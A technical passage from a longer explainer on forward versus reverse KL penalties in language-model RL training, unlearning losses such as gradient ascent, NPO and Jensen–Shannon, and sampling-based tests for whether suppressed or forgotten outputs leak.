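k3 is popular because its value is never negative and usually varies less than k1's. Tang and Munos found k3-style losses in the published pseudocode for GRPO and in open-source training libraries. (They call KL(π_ref || π) "reverse KL", the opposite of the usage here.) This complicates the comparison by Li and colleagues, whose reverse KL baseline followed the standard GRPO implementation. If that included the usual k3 loss, the baseline was also pulling in the forward direction.

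The mistake often has little effect. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics at β = 0.001, and k3 gave about the same trade-off between reward and KL as the correct gradient. The policy had stayed close to the reference model, where the two directions of KL nearly agree. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, the two models started much further apart, and the k3 loss barely reduced the reverse KL.

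Suppression is a harder case because a policy can be close to the reference model overall but far from it on the suppressed output. After training cuts insults from 10% to 0.1%, the reverse KL is only 0.10, but k3 pushes insults back up 21 times as hard as reverse KL would. In the two-level shop example at β = 0.05, a developer counting on the reverse KL optimum would expect about one insult in four billion replies. k3 instead pushes the policy toward the forward KL optimum, which has about one in 210. The push also comes in bursts, because at a leak rate of 0.1%, nearly all of it comes from the one sample in a thousand that contains an insult, which has a weight of about 100.

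Code usually computes the penalty separately for each token, which ignores how an early token affects later ones. Suppose the opening "Oh, wonderful" is almost as likely under the reference model as under the policy, but the policy follows it with sarcasm that the reference model would rarely write. A per-token loss hardly penalizes the opening, even though it leads to the sarcasm.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by penalizing each token for its own log-ratio plus those of all later tokens in the response. In the paper's main test with a large model, the model solved a larger share of mathematics problems within 16 attempts with this penalty than with the usual KL losses. The penalty also kept entropy higher and the policy closer to the reference model. The method uses reverse KL, so the implementation may explain some of the variety lost under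 "reverse KL" in other studies.

A common alternative is to subtract the KL penalty from the reward. This works in ordinary policy-gradient training, but Yao and colleagues show that it distorts GRPO, which subtracts the average reward of a group of responses and divides by the standard deviation. For example, if two correct answers to a prompt have log-ratios of 9 and 11, their penalized rewards at β = 0.001 are 0.991 and 0.989, which GRPO normalizes to +1 and −1. Normalization thus turns a negligible difference in penalty into a full-strength training signal, and reducing β does not weaken it. Yao and colleagues therefore subtract the KL penalty after normalizing the reward.

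### A check to run before training

Tang and Munos tested the estimators on a softmax over 100 outcomes, where they could compute the exact gradient. A smaller test is enough to catch these errors. It runs the training code on the two-outcome example from the table, with insults at 10% in the reference model and 1% in the policy, all rewards set to zero, and β set to 1. The test averages the penalty's gradient over about a million samples. A result near −0.024 means the code penalizes reverse KL, −0.090 means it penalizes forward KL, and 0 means it applies no penalty on average.

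A second check requires two-token replies. The policy and the reference model both choose the first token, A or B, with equal probability. Their next-token probabilities match after A, but the reverse KL between them is 0.1 after B. The gradient of the full reverse KL with respect to B's score is 0.025, but code that treats each token separately gives 0.

A final check is to train the two-level shop example to convergence with the full loss, including any normalization and clipping. Ordinary policy-gradient training at β = 0.25 should end near 0.20% insults under reverse KL and 2.03% under forward KL. GRPO's normalization changes the effective reward, so GRPO may differ from both results even if the KL term is correct.

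### Preserving only the wanted modes

The argument for forward KL is that it preserves the reference model's modes, but this makes suppression harder because the unwanted behavior is one of those modes. A forward KL penalty pulls the policy toward every output in proportion to its reference probability. If the reference model insults 10% of customers, a tenth of that pull is toward insults, and only the reward opposes it.

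DPH-RL avoids this by storing only correct answers. Its forward KL term is a fitting loss toward a filtered target, applied to problems where the starting model was already reliable. The same idea suits suppression. Suppose a developer keeps the reward but replaces the reference model in the forward KL penalty with only its acceptable responses. If acceptable replies earn a reward of 1 and insults earn 0, the optimum is exactly the filtered target at every positive β. The penalty no longer pulls the model toward insults, so even a small reward gap removes them. But training preserves any insult that passes the filter.

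GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum under forward KL can also include outputs that the reference model never produces, if they score higher than everything it does produce. Suppose the shop's scorer mistakenly gives 2 to requests for a card number, which the reference model never makes. At β = 0.25, 76% of replies become card requests under forward KL, and none do under reverse KL. If the scorer might be wrong, a developer who uses the filtered forward KL penalty should therefore keep a reverse KL penalty as well, and accept that the optimum will then include a little of the suppressed behavior.

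### Why on-policy training forgets less

Reinforcement learning has some tendency to stay close to the starting model even without a penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty. They then tested the resulting models on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and coding. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained with GRPO kept much more of their earlier ability than those trained with supervised fine-tuning.

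GRPO caused less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning because it trained on the policy's own samples. Supervised training on only the correct answers from fresh policy samples caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while an offline method that lowered the probability of incorrect answers caused about as much as ordinary fine-tuning. The best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL from the starting model to the trained one, measured on the new task. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image-classification experiment, where reverse KL explained 93%.

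Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealized conditions, policy-gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward reaches the fully successful policy with the lowest reverse KL from the starting model. If the policy class is sufficiently flexible, that policy is the filtered target. Real training can miss this target. In the "1 or 2" runs, both numbers passed, so the closest successful policy would have kept both, but nearly every run dropped one.

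These experiments measured the accidental loss of useful skills, so applying their results to behavior that a model is meant to lose is an inference. On-policy training's tendency to preserve earlier behavior is helpful on the training prompts, where it favors removing the insults and leaving the other replies alone, but it may be a drawback on other prompts. If the shop trains only on complaints about deliveries, on-policy training also tends to preserve insults in reply to questions about billing. The suppressed behavior could then survive largely intact on topics the training prompts did not cover.

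Deeper suppression also raises forward KL, which predicted forgetting. Cutting insults from 10% of replies to one in a thousand gives a forward KL of 0.37, and cutting them to one in a million gives 1.06, even if all other replies keep the same proportions relative to one another. Nobody has shown that this increase damages other skills, and reverse KL, which predicted forgetting nearly as well in the small experiment, never exceeds 0.105 here. Coverage is the more practical concern, so a developer who wants a behavior gone everywhere should draw training prompts from every setting where it might appear, and test on settings that training left out.

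## Choosing the losses for unlearning

Unlearning requires choosing a forget loss and a retain loss. The forget loss drives the model away from its current outputs on the forget set. The retain loss, often a divergence from the reference model, preserves its behavior on the retain set. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two.

The usual ideal is the retrained model, which a developer would get by training again without the forget set. Suppose the shop's model has memorized where a customer lives. When asked for her city, it answers Leeds 90% of the time, York 6%, Hull 3% and "I don't know" 1%. A model trained without her record might answer York 45% of the time, Hull 30%, Leeds 15% and "I don't know" 10%. It still outputs Leeds sometimes because Leeds is a reasonable guess, whereas the filtered target would never output Leeds.

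Retraining costs too much for a large model, so developers use substitutes. In the table, y is the memorized answer and u = π(y)/π_ref(y).

| Forget loss | Quantity to minimize | Lowest value | Where the probability goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | log π(y) | none | not specified |
| Negative preference optimization | (2/β) · log(1 + u^β) | 0 | not specified |
| KL to a refusal | −log π(refusal) | 0 | the refusal |
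| Jensen–Shannon to a refusal | JS(π, refusal) | 0 | the refusal |
| KL to uniform | KL(π \|\| uniform) | 0 | evenly over all tokens |

### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent on the forget set maximizes −log π(y), the loss that ordinary training minimizes. This loss grows without limit as π(y) approaches zero.

The gradient on Leeds's logit has magnitude 1 − π(Leeds), which is 0.1 at the start and 0.99 once Leeds has fallen to 1%. The gradient is therefore largest when the answer is almost gone, and because parameters are shared, these large updates also change the rest of the model's behavior. The loss doesn't specify a replacement answer. York gains the most probability at first, through the squeezing effect, but if training continues, the model ends up producing gibberish.

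Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call this catastrophic collapse. They tested Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 fictitious authors. TOFU measures forget quality by the p-value of a test comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one. A value above 0.05 means only that the test did not detect a difference. On the task of forgetting two authors, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth training step and then deteriorated drastically. Stopping early can help, but the best time to stop varied between tasks with no clear pattern.

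### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is DPO without a preferred answer. Deleting the preferred response from the DPO loss and rescaling leaves (2/β) · log(1 + u^β), which cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

weight = 2u^β / (1 + u^β)

The weight is 1 at the start, when u = 1, and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. At β = 0.1, it is 0.77 when the answer has a hundredth of its original probability and 0.40 when it has a millionth. At β = 1, it is 0.02 when the answer has a hundredth of its original probability. As β approaches 0, NPO turns into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simple logistic model, the parameters drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

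On TOFU, when the forget set held 5% of the authors, only the NPO-based methods exceeded a forget quality of 0.05. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss did so while keeping most of the model's other abilities. With more weight on the retain loss, that method exceeded 0.05 even at 90%.

NPO also doesn't specify what the model should say instead, but the results were more useful than gibberish. With a retain loss, the model gave fluent wrong answers in the style of the originals, much as a retrained model would. Raising the retain weight from 0 to 2 improved both forget quality and general ability, but raising it further to 5 lowered forget quality. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the specific fact.

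The paper also found that KL(π || π_ref) on the forget set exploded under gradient ascent, but grew slowly under NPO and settled at a moderate level. It concludes that a moderate, stable divergence is preferable, and that maximizing this KL, as some earlier work did, may be a poor choice.

The shop example shows why. On the question about the customer, the retrained model has a KL of 1.56 from the reference model. A policy that always refuses has a KL of 4.6, and one that always produces a string with a one-in-a-billion probability under the reference model has a KL of 20.7. The policy with the highest possible KL always produces the string with the lowest probability under the reference model, which is nonsense.

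### Training toward a refusal

A developer can keep the model from producing nonsense by specifying what it should say instead. The simplest way is supervised training on "I don't know", which minimizes forward KL to a target that always refuses. Reverse KL to this target would be infinite, as with the filtered target.

The KL loss is bounded below but not above. *Unlearning That Lasts*, which introduces the Jensen–Shannon method JensUn, argues that the KL loss's main weakness is at the start of training. If q is the probability of the refusal's next token, the absolute values of the gradient over all softmax scores sum to 2(1 − q) under KL and q(1 − q) · log((1 + q)/q) under Jensen–Shannon divergence.

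| Probability of the refusal token | KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.00 | 0.007 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 0.046 |
| 10% | 1.80 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The retain loss starts with zero gradient because the policy still equals the reference model. A KL forget loss therefore makes its largest changes before the retain loss can counteract them. With Jensen–Shannon, the forget gradient starts near zero and grows gradually, so the retain loss can counteract its effects as they develop. However, Jensen–Shannon starts slowly if the model assigns the refusal an extremely low probability.

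*Forgetting-MarI* (2025) uses Jensen–Shannon divergence differently, to compare the model's outputs with and without the sensitive material, and likewise attributes stable training to its upper limit of log 2. But a loss doesn't need an upper limit to have a bounded gradient. KL to a refusal can be arbitrarily large, yet its gradient over the scores never exceeds 2. Gradient ascent collapses because its loss has no lower limit, whereas KL to a refusal is never negative.

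JensUn's main test used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 100 questions on niche historical topics, such as the Cod Wars. For the forget score, a question counts as remembered if the model answers any of several rewordings correctly, including versions placed after unrelated questions with their answers. Win rate compares the model's general replies with those of the original model, so 0.50 is ideal. The last two columns give forget scores after further fine-tuning, either on unrelated data or on the retain set.

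| Method | Forget score | Retain accuracy | Win rate | After unrelated data | After retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76% | 60.1% | 0.50 | | |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 0% | 0 | | |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 2% | 46.8% | 0.22 | 51% | 53% |
| NPO | 6% | 44.8% | 0.27 | | |
| RMU (alters internal representations) | 12% | 59.1% | 0.37 | 14% | 24% |
| KL | 1% | 51.3% | 0.36 | 40% | 51% |
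| JensUn | 0% | 56.0% | 0.48 | 3% | 23% |

KL and Jensen–Shannon differ most clearly in the relearning columns. Both methods appeared to remove the facts, but fine-tuning on unrelated data brought back 40% of them under KL and 3% under JensUn. Fine-tuning on the retain set brought back 23% under JensUn, about the same as under RMU. Doubling the unlearning steps lowered JensUn's figure to 3% but left KL's at 51%. In a harder test, 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on the forget questions for two of the five topics restored 15% of the answers on the other three.

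The comparison does not isolate the effect of the forget loss, because JensUn also uses Jensen–Shannon divergence on the retain set. JensUn's advantage is smaller on the harder RWKU benchmark, where Phi-3-Mini was trained to forget ten famous people. Its forget score was 16% on fill-in-the-blank questions and 6% on ordinary ones, compared with 55% and 50% for NPO. Retain accuracy fell from about 60% to about 42%. With twenty people to forget, JensUn's forget scores rose to 20% and 17%.

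Models trained to refuse some questions can also refuse harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to answer "I don't know" often gave that answer to common-knowledge questions. With JensUn, refusals or degenerate answers made up 4.2% of 4,000 replies to related questions that the model should still have answered.

A refusal can also hide an answer without removing it. *Balancing Forget Quality and Model Utility* (Wang, Zi et al., 2025) tested unlearned models by asking where a fictitious author, Hina Ameen, was born. Models trained to refuse declined to answer. But when they were given the opening words of a reply stating her birthplace, their most likely next word was the correct city, Karachi. This happened because training had raised the probability of beginning a refusal, and the supplied words skipped that beginning. One example is little evidence of how often this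 happens.

### Spreading probability evenly

A forget loss can instead push the model toward giving every token the same probability. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) does this with a loss computed from the largest and the average softmax score. The loss is zero only when all the scores are equal. It has a lower bound, unlike the loss used in gradient ascent, and its gradient does not vanish as the scores become nearly equal.

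With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a uniform distribution gives the correct city's token a probability of one in 100,000, and gives the same probability to nearly 100,000 tokens that make no sense there. The resulting reply is safe, but it is so noisy that it is useless and shows that something has been removed.

The direction of KL also matters. KL(π || uniform) never exceeds the logarithm of the vocabulary size, about 11.5 here, whereas KL(uniform || π) has no upper limit. KL(uniform || π) also weights all tokens equally, so nearly all its weight falls on tokens that no sensible reply would contain.

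### Fitting a teacher that has lost the fact

Wang, Zi and colleagues try to remove the fact while keeping the rest of the distribution. They first fine-tune a copy of the model on the forget set and note which tokens' scores rise. They then build a teacher by subtracting eight times each rise from the original score, leaving all other scores unchanged. They train the policy to match this teacher on the forget set. In the shop example, the teacher would sharply lower the probability of Leeds and move most of the lost probability to York and Hull.

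They fitted the same teacher in both directions on TOFU:

| Share of authors to forget | Forget quality, forward KL | Forget quality, reverse KL | Probability of the forgotten answer, forward KL | Probability of the forgotten answer, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.48 | 0.97 | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| 5% | 0.00003 | 0.79 | 17.4% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 0.00000001 | 0.52 | 25.7% | 3.9% |

Among the language-model experiments here, this is the cleanest comparison of forward and reverse KL for unlearning, and reverse KL does clearly better. Wang, Zi and colleagues attribute the result to reverse KL being zero-forcing, unlike forward KL. That can't be the whole explanation, since a policy able to match the teacher would have the same optimum under both losses. The gradients during training also differ. Suppose the teacher gives Leeds a probability of 0.01%, while the policy has reached 1%, still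 a hundred times too high, with the other answers in the right proportions. The gradient on Leeds's logit is then 0.010 under forward KL and 0.046 under reverse KL, so forward KL lowers Leeds's probability more slowly at this point.

### Comparing divergences in image models

*A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence* (Novello, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) makes the widest comparison of divergences for unlearning. It studies diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. Its method replaces an unwanted concept with an anchor concept, so that a prompt for Grumpy Cat might produce an ordinary cat. Every f-divergence has the same optimal solution, but the gradients differ.

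Each denoising step is a Gaussian with fixed variance, so the losses are simple. If d is the squared distance between the current output and the anchor's output, the KL loss is d. The squared Hellinger loss has the same gradient multiplied by e^(−d), and the chi-square loss has it multiplied by e^d. At d = 2, these factors are 0.14 and 7.4. On the examples furthest from their anchor, Hellinger therefore makes much smaller updates than KL, and chi-square makes much larger ones. Jensen–Shannon's updates toward a refusal start small for a similar reason.

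The experiments mostly support Hellinger for preserving other concepts. After Grumpy Cat was removed from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a classifier recognized 97% of the Snoopy images under Hellinger and 70% under KL. But it also recognized 70% of the Grumpy Cat images under Hellinger and only 53% under KL, so Hellinger may preserve other concepts better partly because it removes the target less completely.

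Novello and colleagues recommend Hellinger by default and chi-square for stronger removal, but their results on nudity don't fully support this. On a standard set of prompts, the models still produced nudity 6% of the time under Hellinger, 12% under KL and 20% under chi-square. On one set of adversarial prompts, KL did best, at 6%, against 16% for Hellinger and 25% for chi-square.

Novello and colleagues also tested versions that estimate the divergence with a second network, which is necessary when the divergence has no simple formula. When they removed Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 2.1, the classifier still recognized it in half the images under Hellinger, 80% under Jensen–Shannon and all of them under KL. They attribute the disruptive behavior of these versions to imprecise estimates from small batches.

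In language models too, when the target is attainable, the choice of divergence mainly determines how large the gradient is on examples far from the target. A learning-rate schedule can't reproduce this, because it scales a whole batch at once. The results don't show how forward and reverse KL differ, because KL is the same in both directions for two Gaussians with equal variance. A language model's distributions over tokens don't have this symmetry.

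### Maximizing a divergence in federated learning

In federated learning, several clients train one shared model without pooling their data. *f-fum* (Karimian, Bagheri and colleagues, 2026) removes the influence of some of that data from image classifiers. Each client first maximizes an f-divergence between the current model and the original on the data to forget, then minimizes a KL-based loss on the rest, and the two phases alternate.

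The best divergence depended on the task. The table shows accuracy on clean images after removing data that contained a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the classifier give the label an attacker chose.

| Task | KL | Jensen–Shannon | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, remove one of 10 clients | 71.8% | 72.7% | 72.9% |
| CIFAR-10, remove one of 5 clients | 69.6% | 77.5% | 77.2% |
| CIFAR-10, remove 2% of data from each of 10 clients | 68.6% | 73.4% | 57.9% |
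| Fashion-MNIST, remove 2% of data from each of 5 clients | 71.6% | 78.0% | 48.2% |

Jensen–Shannon is the most dependable here, and chi-square the least. But clean accuracy does not show whether the backdoor is gone. On CIFAR-100, Karimian and colleagues also measured how often the hidden pattern still triggered it. The rates were 1.0% under Jensen–Shannon and 2.2% under KL with ten clients, but 8.0% and 5.8% with five. They warn that Jensen–Shannon's bounded value does not guarantee bounded gradients or stable training.

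These numbers transfer poorly to language models. A classifier that moves away from its old output can only switch to another label from a short list, whereas a language model can move to any string. NPO's result is a direct reason not to maximize a divergence in language models. The need to alternate with a retain phase seems to carry over. In a small illustration, maximizing the divergence without that phase ruined the decision boundary, and repairing it amounted to retraining.

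### FLAT on language models

*LLM Unlearning via Loss Adjustment with Only Forget Data* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares four divergences on language models. Its method, FLAT, uses neither a retain set nor a reference model. FLAT pairs each answer to be forgotten with a template answer, usually "I don't know", and maximizes an estimate of the f-divergence between the two kinds of answer. Like the preference losses of Haldar, Wang and colleagues, it uses the divergence to separate good answers from bad ones.

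For each pair, let P_t and P_f be the average token probabilities of the template and the forgotten answer. The losses are:

- Total variation: ½ tanh(P_f) − ½ tanh(P_t)
- KL: e^(P_f − 1) − P_t
- Chi-square: P_f + P_f²/4 − P_t
- Jensen–Shannon: −log(2σ(−P_f)) − log(2σ(P_t)), where σ is the logistic function

All four losses are bounded because P_t and P_f lie between 0 and 1. These divergences differ in other settings because some can become infinite, but that can't happen here, so choosing among them only mildly reweights the two answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues accordingly say that the four perform similarly. On the Harry Potter books, accuracy on general benchmarks ranged only from 46.8% to 46.9% with OPT-2.7B.

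Their results on the MUSE benchmark of BBC news articles are not similar at all. The scores measure overlap with the correct text, out of 100:

| Model | Verbatim recall of forget set | Knowledge of forget set | Knowledge of retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Total variation | 1.7 | 13.6 | 31.8 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1.9 | 36.2 | 38.5 |
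| Chi-square | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| KL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

KL and chi-square destroyed almost all the knowledge that the model should have kept. Their formulas may explain why. As the template answer becomes certain, the weight on raising its probability further stays at 1 under KL and chi-square, but falls from 0.5 to 0.21 under total variation and to 0.27 under Jensen–Shannon. With no retain loss to oppose it, the constant weight may have led the model to answer "I don't know" to every question about the news. Nobody has tested this explanation, but the results in the table are a good reason not to treat the four divergences as interchangeable.

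### Forward or reverse KL on the retain set

Papers disagree about which direction of KL divergence is standard for the retain loss. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls forward KL, KL(π_ref || π), the standard choice, and Wang, Zi and colleagues also use it. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) uses reverse KL, KL(π || π_ref), as do Zhang and colleagues. *Unlearning What Matters* and the quantization paper both credit the 2024 paper that introduced TOFU. A developer who wants a particular direction should therefore check the code.

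Both directions are easy to compute on the retain set because the trainer can feed a fixed text to both models and compare their full next-token distributions at each position, without sampling replies. Neither direction detects changes that appear only after words the retain texts do not contain.

The two directions protect against different kinds of damage. Suppose a retain prompt is "Which of the shop's depots is busiest?", and the reference model answers Leeds 60% of the time and York 40%. Unlearning the customer's city may make Leeds less likely here too, and it may also make the model refuse. The table gives the penalty for each.

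| Change on the retain prompt | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds falls from 60% to 6%, York gains | 1.04 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Leeds falls from 60% to 0.06%, York gains | 3.78 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| A refusal rises from one in a million to 10% | 0.11 | 1.06 | 0.04 |

Forward KL helps the model keep answers it used to give. Reverse KL penalizes a large drop in those answers' probability almost as much as a near-total one, but it penalizes new kinds of output ten times as heavily as forward KL does, so it is better at stopping refusals or gibberish from spreading beyond the forget set. Jensen–Shannon's penalties are small throughout, partly because its curvature is a quarter of KL's, so it needs a larger weight.

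### When forget and retain material overlap

Overlap can also make the retain loss preserve what training should remove. Suppose a retain prompt asks for a sample delivery label, and the reference model fills in the customer's real address 1% of the time. Reducing that rate to one in a million adds a penalty of 0.082 under forward KL and 0.010 under reverse KL, so forward KL penalizes the removal about eight times as much. A developer who uses forward KL should first search the reference model's outputs on retain prompts for the material to be forgotten, since checking only the retain texts would miss this problem.

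The closest theoretical treatment again concerns diffusion models. Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding (2026), in *Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, minimize the divergence from the reference model while keeping a required distance from a distribution π_forget that represents the unwanted material. They derive three targets:

- With reverse KL for both measurements, π is proportional to π_ref^(1+t) / π_forget^t.
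- With reverse KL to the reference model and a limit on how likely the policy's outputs are under π_forget, π is proportional to π_ref · exp(−a · π_forget).
- With forward KL for both measurements, π is proportional to π_ref − λ · π_forget.

The constants t, a and λ set the strength of the removal. To see what happens to shared material, suppose the shop's model mentions the secret address in 20% of its replies on some topic, mentions Leeds harmlessly in 30%, and mentions neither in 50%. In π_forget, the proportions are 70%, 29% and 1%. With each constant tuned so that the address appears in 0.56% of replies, the targets are:

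| Target | Address | Harmless mention of Leeds | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered target | 0 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Forward KL for both | 0.56% | 30.4% | 69.1% |
| Reverse KL with a likelihood limit | 0.56% | 9.9% | 89.5% |
| Reverse KL for both | 0.56% | 2.4% | 97.0% |

Forward KL subtracts the forget distribution and leaves most of the shared material. Reverse KL divides by that distribution, so it strongly favors replies rare in the forget set and nearly eliminates the harmless mentions. Khalafi and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a mixture of three Gaussians, where the reverse KL solution pushes the wanted modes away from the forgotten one and the likelihood version does not. The last two rows of the table use the same divergence to stay near the reference model, so they differ entirely because of the forget loss.

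Adding a retain loss can also keep the gradient ascent loss bounded below. If the forget and retain sets contain responses to the same prompts, the forward KL target minimizes gradient ascent plus a forward KL retain loss, provided λ · π_forget stays below π_ref for every output. In the example, that requires λ below 0.29. If λ is larger, or if forget prompts never occur in the retain set, the loss again has no lower bound.

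The image experiments suggest that overlap between the removed concept and the retained ones is a problem for any divergence. When Novello and colleagues removed Salvador Dalí's style, recognition of Snoopy stayed at 100% under Hellinger and fell to 67% under KL. Recognition of Van Gogh's style, which is much closer to Dalí's, fell from 100% to 53% under Hellinger and 50% under KL.

No published experiment seems to compare the two retain directions on a language model with everything else held fixed. Until one does, the best guide is the damage the forget loss is likely to cause. Forward KL suits a forget loss that erases neighboring facts, and reverse KL suits one that trains the model to refuse. A trainer can also use both without an extra pass through either model, since they are computed from the same next-token probabilities. The retain set should include close neighbors of the forgotten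 material, such as other customers in Leeds, because an average over unrelated text would hide the damage to them.

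## Testing whether suppressed outputs return

A calculated leak rate holds only if training reached the optimum, so a developer has to measure the leak rate of the trained model. The developer first decides what counts as a leak, then samples many replies at the settings users will have and compares the results with those of a model that never learned the material. The developer also checks for excessive suppression, lost variety and traces of the material inside the network.

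### Choosing a leak criterion

A keyword search works for a street address but misses paraphrases. Many unlearning benchmarks instead use ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a reply shares, in order, with the correct answer. *Leak@k* gives an example where this fails. The model's reply used almost the same words as the correct answer, but said that a fictitious author mostly writes fantasy instead of historical fiction. ROUGE-L scored the reply 0.8 out of 1, while an entailment model (which checks whether one text implies another) and a language model acting as judge both scored it 0.

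Multiple-choice tests can err in the other direction. In another example from the same paper, a model chose the wrong option but included sensitive information in its written answer. The criterion should therefore apply to the whole reply.

The choice of prompts also affects how much a model appears to remember. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, asking each question in 15 wordings instead of one, and counting a fact as remembered if any answer was correct, raised the measured share of remembered facts by 31% for the original model and by up to 43% for unlearned ones. The paper also found that, on 360 queries, a language-model judge agreed with human judgments far better than ROUGE-L did.

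A judge's errors limit what the test can establish. If the judge misses one leak in five, the true leak rate is 25% higher than the measured one. If it wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, a person must read the flagged replies to confirm a leak rate below 0.1%.

### What one greedy answer hides

Greedy decoding can miss even a very common leak. Suppose the shop's model had only two replies, a refund with probability 55% and an insult with probability 45%, and they began with different words. Greedy decoding would return the refund every time.

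Average leak rates can hide the same problem. *Leak@k* tested a model unlearned with NPO, which lowers the probability of memorized answers. On the TOFU questions about fictitious authors, 19.0% of greedy answers and 20.5% of sampled answers leaked. But on the questions where the greedy answer was clean, sampling raised the leak rate from 0% to 10.7%. The averages stayed close because sampling also lowered the rate from 100% to 62.4% on the questions where the greedy answer leaked, which nearly canceled the increase.

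Greedy decoding also understates harmful behavior in models that have not been through unlearning. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) sampled 1,024 responses to a harmful request from each of three models. For all three, the samples were more toxic on average than the greedy answer.

### How many samples a test needs

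If each reply leaks independently with probability p, the chance of at least one leak in k replies is

1 − (1 − p)^k

At β = 0.05, the optimal policies in the two-level shop example have leak rates of 0.48% under forward KL, 0.083% under the α = ½ divergence and 2.3 × 10⁻⁸% under reverse KL. The chance of at least one insult in 128 replies is then about 46%, 10% and one in 34 million, respectively. In 20 replies, the chance is only 9% under forward KL, so a test that short would usually miss the problem.

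A model with leak rate p produces n clean replies with probability (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. If a test finds no leaks in n replies, the leak rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A thousand clean replies bound the rate at 0.3%, and bounding it at one in a million takes three million. Confirming the reverse KL rate above would take about 13 billion, so developers have to rely partly on theory for leaks this rare.

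Scholten and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which also works when a test finds leaks. One leak in 1,000 replies, for example, gives an upper bound of 0.47%. They applied the bound to a Llama 2 model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books. Its greedy answers suggested that the unlearning had worked, but the upper bound was above 10% for 38% of the questions. The bound also depends on the number of samples, so the model may have leaked less than 10% of the time on those questions. Even 28 replies with no leaks give a bound slightly above 10%.

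For scores between 0 and 1, they use a more general bound, which adds a margin to the observed share of replies above a chosen score. With 1,024 samples and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.8 percentage points. A yes-or-no criterion with no observed leaks bounds the leak rate at 0.3%, which is much tighter when leaks are rare.

These bounds apply only to the prompts in the test. If one of 100 test prompts produces a leak 10% of the time and the others never do, a test that draws ten replies per prompt has a 35% chance of finding no leaks. Drawing more replies to the riskiest prompts would help more than another round on all of them.

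### Measuring repeated sampling with leak@k

The metric leak@k is the expected score of the worst of k replies. With a yes-or-no criterion, it is the chance that at least one of them leaks. To estimate it, a tester draws n replies, where n is at least k, and counts the c that leak. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k replies that contain a leak:

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. The estimate is correct on average and varies less than one from a single batch of k replies because it uses all n replies.

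*Leak@k* sampled n = 200 replies per question. For k = 128, one leak among them gives an estimate of 64%, and no leaks gives zero. But a true value as high as 85% would also be consistent with seeing no leaks. Estimates for single questions are therefore rough, but the average over many questions is stable. In 25 repeated evaluations of one model on TOFU's 400 questions, the standard deviation of the average at k = 128 was only 0.007.

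The paper tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on TOFU, Llama-2-7B on the MUSE news benchmark, and Zephyr-7B on the biology part of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The table shows leak@k on TOFU, scored by entailment on answers sampled from the model's full distribution. The retain score measures answers about authors the model was not meant to forget, and higher is better.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 128 | Retain score |
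|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.791 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.508 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.725 | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.629 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| BLUR-NPO (two-level version of NPO) | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.437 | 0.552 | 0.350 |
| PMC (trains on the model's own preferred answers) | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.096 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
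| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

The scores rise more slowly than they would if every question had the same leak rate. At NPO's average rate of 0.206, leak@8 would then be 0.84 instead of 0.476. Some questions must leak often and others rarely, so a tester should calculate leak@k for each question before averaging.

RULE stands for Robust Unlearning under LEak@k metric and is unrelated to the 2025 paper called *RULE*. It starts from an unlearned model, samples 20 answers to each forget question, expands the forget set with those that leak, and trains again. It repeats this cycle three times. Unlike ordinary unlearning, which covers only the listed answers, RULE also targets the wordings the model produces.

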